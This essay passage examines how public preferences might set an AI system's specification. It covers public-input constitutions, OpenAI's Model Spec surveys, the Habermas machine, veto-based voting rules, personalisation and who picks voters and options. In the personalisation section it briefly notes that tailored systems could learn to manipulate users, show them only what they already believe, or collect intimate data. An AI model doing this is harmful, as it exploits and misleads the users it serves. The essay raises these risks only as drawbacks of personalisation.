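*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. But it also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose apply to everyone.

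Good performance shows that public input needn't make a model worse, but not that a majority would prefer the finished list to any other, since participants voted on each guideline separately and the researchers then rewrote them. *C3AI* adds that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. It reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that some disagreements led to changes.

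Such a survey can show where the document departs from what people want, but it isn't a vote, because OpenAI decides which changes to make. The latest version, published on 29 October 2026, keeps this arrangement. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values that OpenAI has reorganised the document around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the text and sets the limits, and has invited the public to comment on the values and how the document balances them. The company acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version.

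Broad agreement with five values does little by itself to help choose a specification, because the values often conflict. Two people who both support honesty and harm minimisation may still want caution settings as different as 10 and 90.

### The Habermas machine and its critics

The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses a Condorcet method to help a group find a statement of its common ground. The members write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 statements from them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the Condorcet method selects one. After four rounds of drafting, the members themselves rank the four selected statements, and the same method picks the winner.

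That rule is the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majority victories. Tessler and colleagues found that members' views moved closer together when they used the machine.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a Condorcet method is a poor way to find common ground because it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but an average effect doesn't protect the minority in any particular group.

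Chooi and colleagues propose using a stronger protection that Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. A group with 30% of the voters can veto an option if more than 70% of all the options are ones that every member prefers to it. Larger groups need a smaller share of the options. The options that no group can veto form the proportional veto core.

On the caution scale, this can give a very different result from majority rule. Suppose 55% of people want a setting of 20, 45% want 90, and everyone prefers settings closer to their own. The majority winner is 20. But the minority can veto 20, because it prefers every higher setting to 20. Those settings make up 80% of the scale, and the minority needs to prefer only a little over 55% of it for a veto. By the same rule, the minority can veto everything below 45 and the majority can veto everything above 45, so only 45 remains.

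This compromise depends on which options are on the list. If half of them lay between 80 and 100 and the rest were spread evenly below 80, the same reasoning would give 72 with the same voter preferences. The median would still be 20. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the mix of options. They see the dependence as useful because it lets a small minority veto an insulting statement that a language model produces only occasionally.

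They tested several rules with 100 artificial voters, created by having a language model play people with different backgrounds, and 100 statements on each of six topics. They applied each rule to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then calculated what share of the voters they would have to disregard in every group to prevent any group from vetoing the winner. For the Schulze method, this share averaged between 0.3% and 1.1%, depending on the topic. For a rule based on vetoes, it was never more than 0.14%, and for plurality rule it was between 1.3% and 8.7%.

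The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule, but its winners were usually close to acceptable by this standard. The danger to minorities exists in principle, and it may be greater in groups more sharply divided than these artificial ones.

### Voting on each decision

A developer could also build a vote into the system instead of choosing a specification. Conitzer and colleagues describe a version in which a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response. For each prompt, the system would generate many candidate responses and simulate a vote on them among a representative set of people.

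Wojtowicz and colleagues study two rules of this general kind for choices between two responses. Voting by issues counts each person's estimated preferences as a vote for one response and settles each choice separately, using a rule such as majority rule. Under random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would want. If 60% of people think the assistant should give a certain dose, it always does so under majority voting, but only 60% of the time under random dictatorship.

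They prove that under both rules nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and that if everyone has the same preferences, the rule follows them. They also show that a single model can reproduce the average results of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes.

These proofs assume that a person's welfare is a sum over all the system's choices, so what someone wants in one case can't depend on what the system does in another. That assumption seemed doubtful for caution and deference. Random answers might be acceptable for political questions but alarming for medical ones, where two patients with the same question could get different advice.

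Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do compared with maximising total welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care a great deal and almost everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. They didn't find this pattern in any of their four datasets, where the loss of welfare was limited. But in the dataset on language models, random dictatorship, RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than choosing between responses at random would have.

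The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximising the total subject to that minimum. Average welfare is then lower, and it falls further as the minimum rises.

### Why choose only one specification?

If people want different things, a developer could let the system behave differently for each of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model that follows the majority suits the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly on all three.

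Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because it helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else's answers worse. But it is a Pareto improvement only if nobody minds what answers other people receive, and Paul would mind.

Some behaviour also affects third parties, whatever anyone thinks of it. A user who wants false information, or help in harming somebody, isn't expressing a private taste. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes personalisation within shared limits:

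| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Should it vary between users? |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly affects the user | Tone, length, format, technical level | Yes |
| Sensitive | Value-laden topics, vulnerable users | Only with safeguards, such as transparency and user control |
| Affects others or concerns basic facts | Accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | No |

Medical caution falls into more than one of these rows. Users could choose how many warnings they see, since a nurse may need none. The facts about a drug should be the same for everyone. A parent asking about a child's dose is deciding for someone else, so the case for a common rule is stronger.

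Personalisation has its own drawbacks. Gârbacea discusses systems that learn how to manipulate their users, show them only what they already believe, or collect intimate information about them. Conitzer and colleagues add that several systems with different goals could conflict, and that some institutions need a single system. A national government, for example, may want one system that will affect all its citizens.

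OpenAI's October 2026 update partly makes this division. Infobae reports that the company removed most of its detailed rules on style, on the grounds that style should depend on each user's preferences, language and culture. The document keeps some firmer standards, including objectivity. A user may ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it guesses that the user wants to hear it.

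People can disagree about which behaviours should be allowed to vary. The update also dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that these were never matters of style and should have become more prominent. So a group that personalises most behaviour still has to decide together what may vary. This is a smaller decision than choosing a whole specification, but the options have no obvious order along an axis, and many people's preferences about them are bound to be nosy.

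### Who votes, and on what?

Voting theory starts with a given list of voters and options, but Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that an AI system's designers must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the values of society as a whole, because the decisions determine what those values are.

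Each decision can change the result even if the voting rule is strategy-proof. Suppose three patients want medical caution settings of 10, 30 and 40, and three doctors want 50, 60 and 80. The patients alone would choose 30, and the doctors alone would choose 60. If all six vote, every setting from 40 to 50 is a weak winner. Theorems about medians don't determine which of these groups the developer should ask.

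In RLHF, the developer decides whose preferences count when it hires people to compare responses. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's reviewers for one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative panel, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

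Whoever writes the options has power too. If the developer offers the three patients only settings from 50 upwards, all three will choose 50, and the developer can truthfully report a unanimous vote. Language models that draft the options can have a similar effect. In experiments by Chooi and colleagues, a model that wrote its own compromise statements did well with a politically mixed group of artificial voters but much worse when all of them were conservative.

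The choice of axis is harder to notice. A panel that votes on "caution" may never consider having the assistant ask more questions before it answers, which might satisfy people at both ends of the scale. Redefining the dimensions can also change which package wins, as in the council's vote on schools and roads.

Baum regards some ways of influencing such a process as legitimate, like persuading people by argument, and others as abuses, like asking loaded questions or letting only one's allies vote. To tell them apart, designers need an ethical standard that doesn't come from the vote itself.
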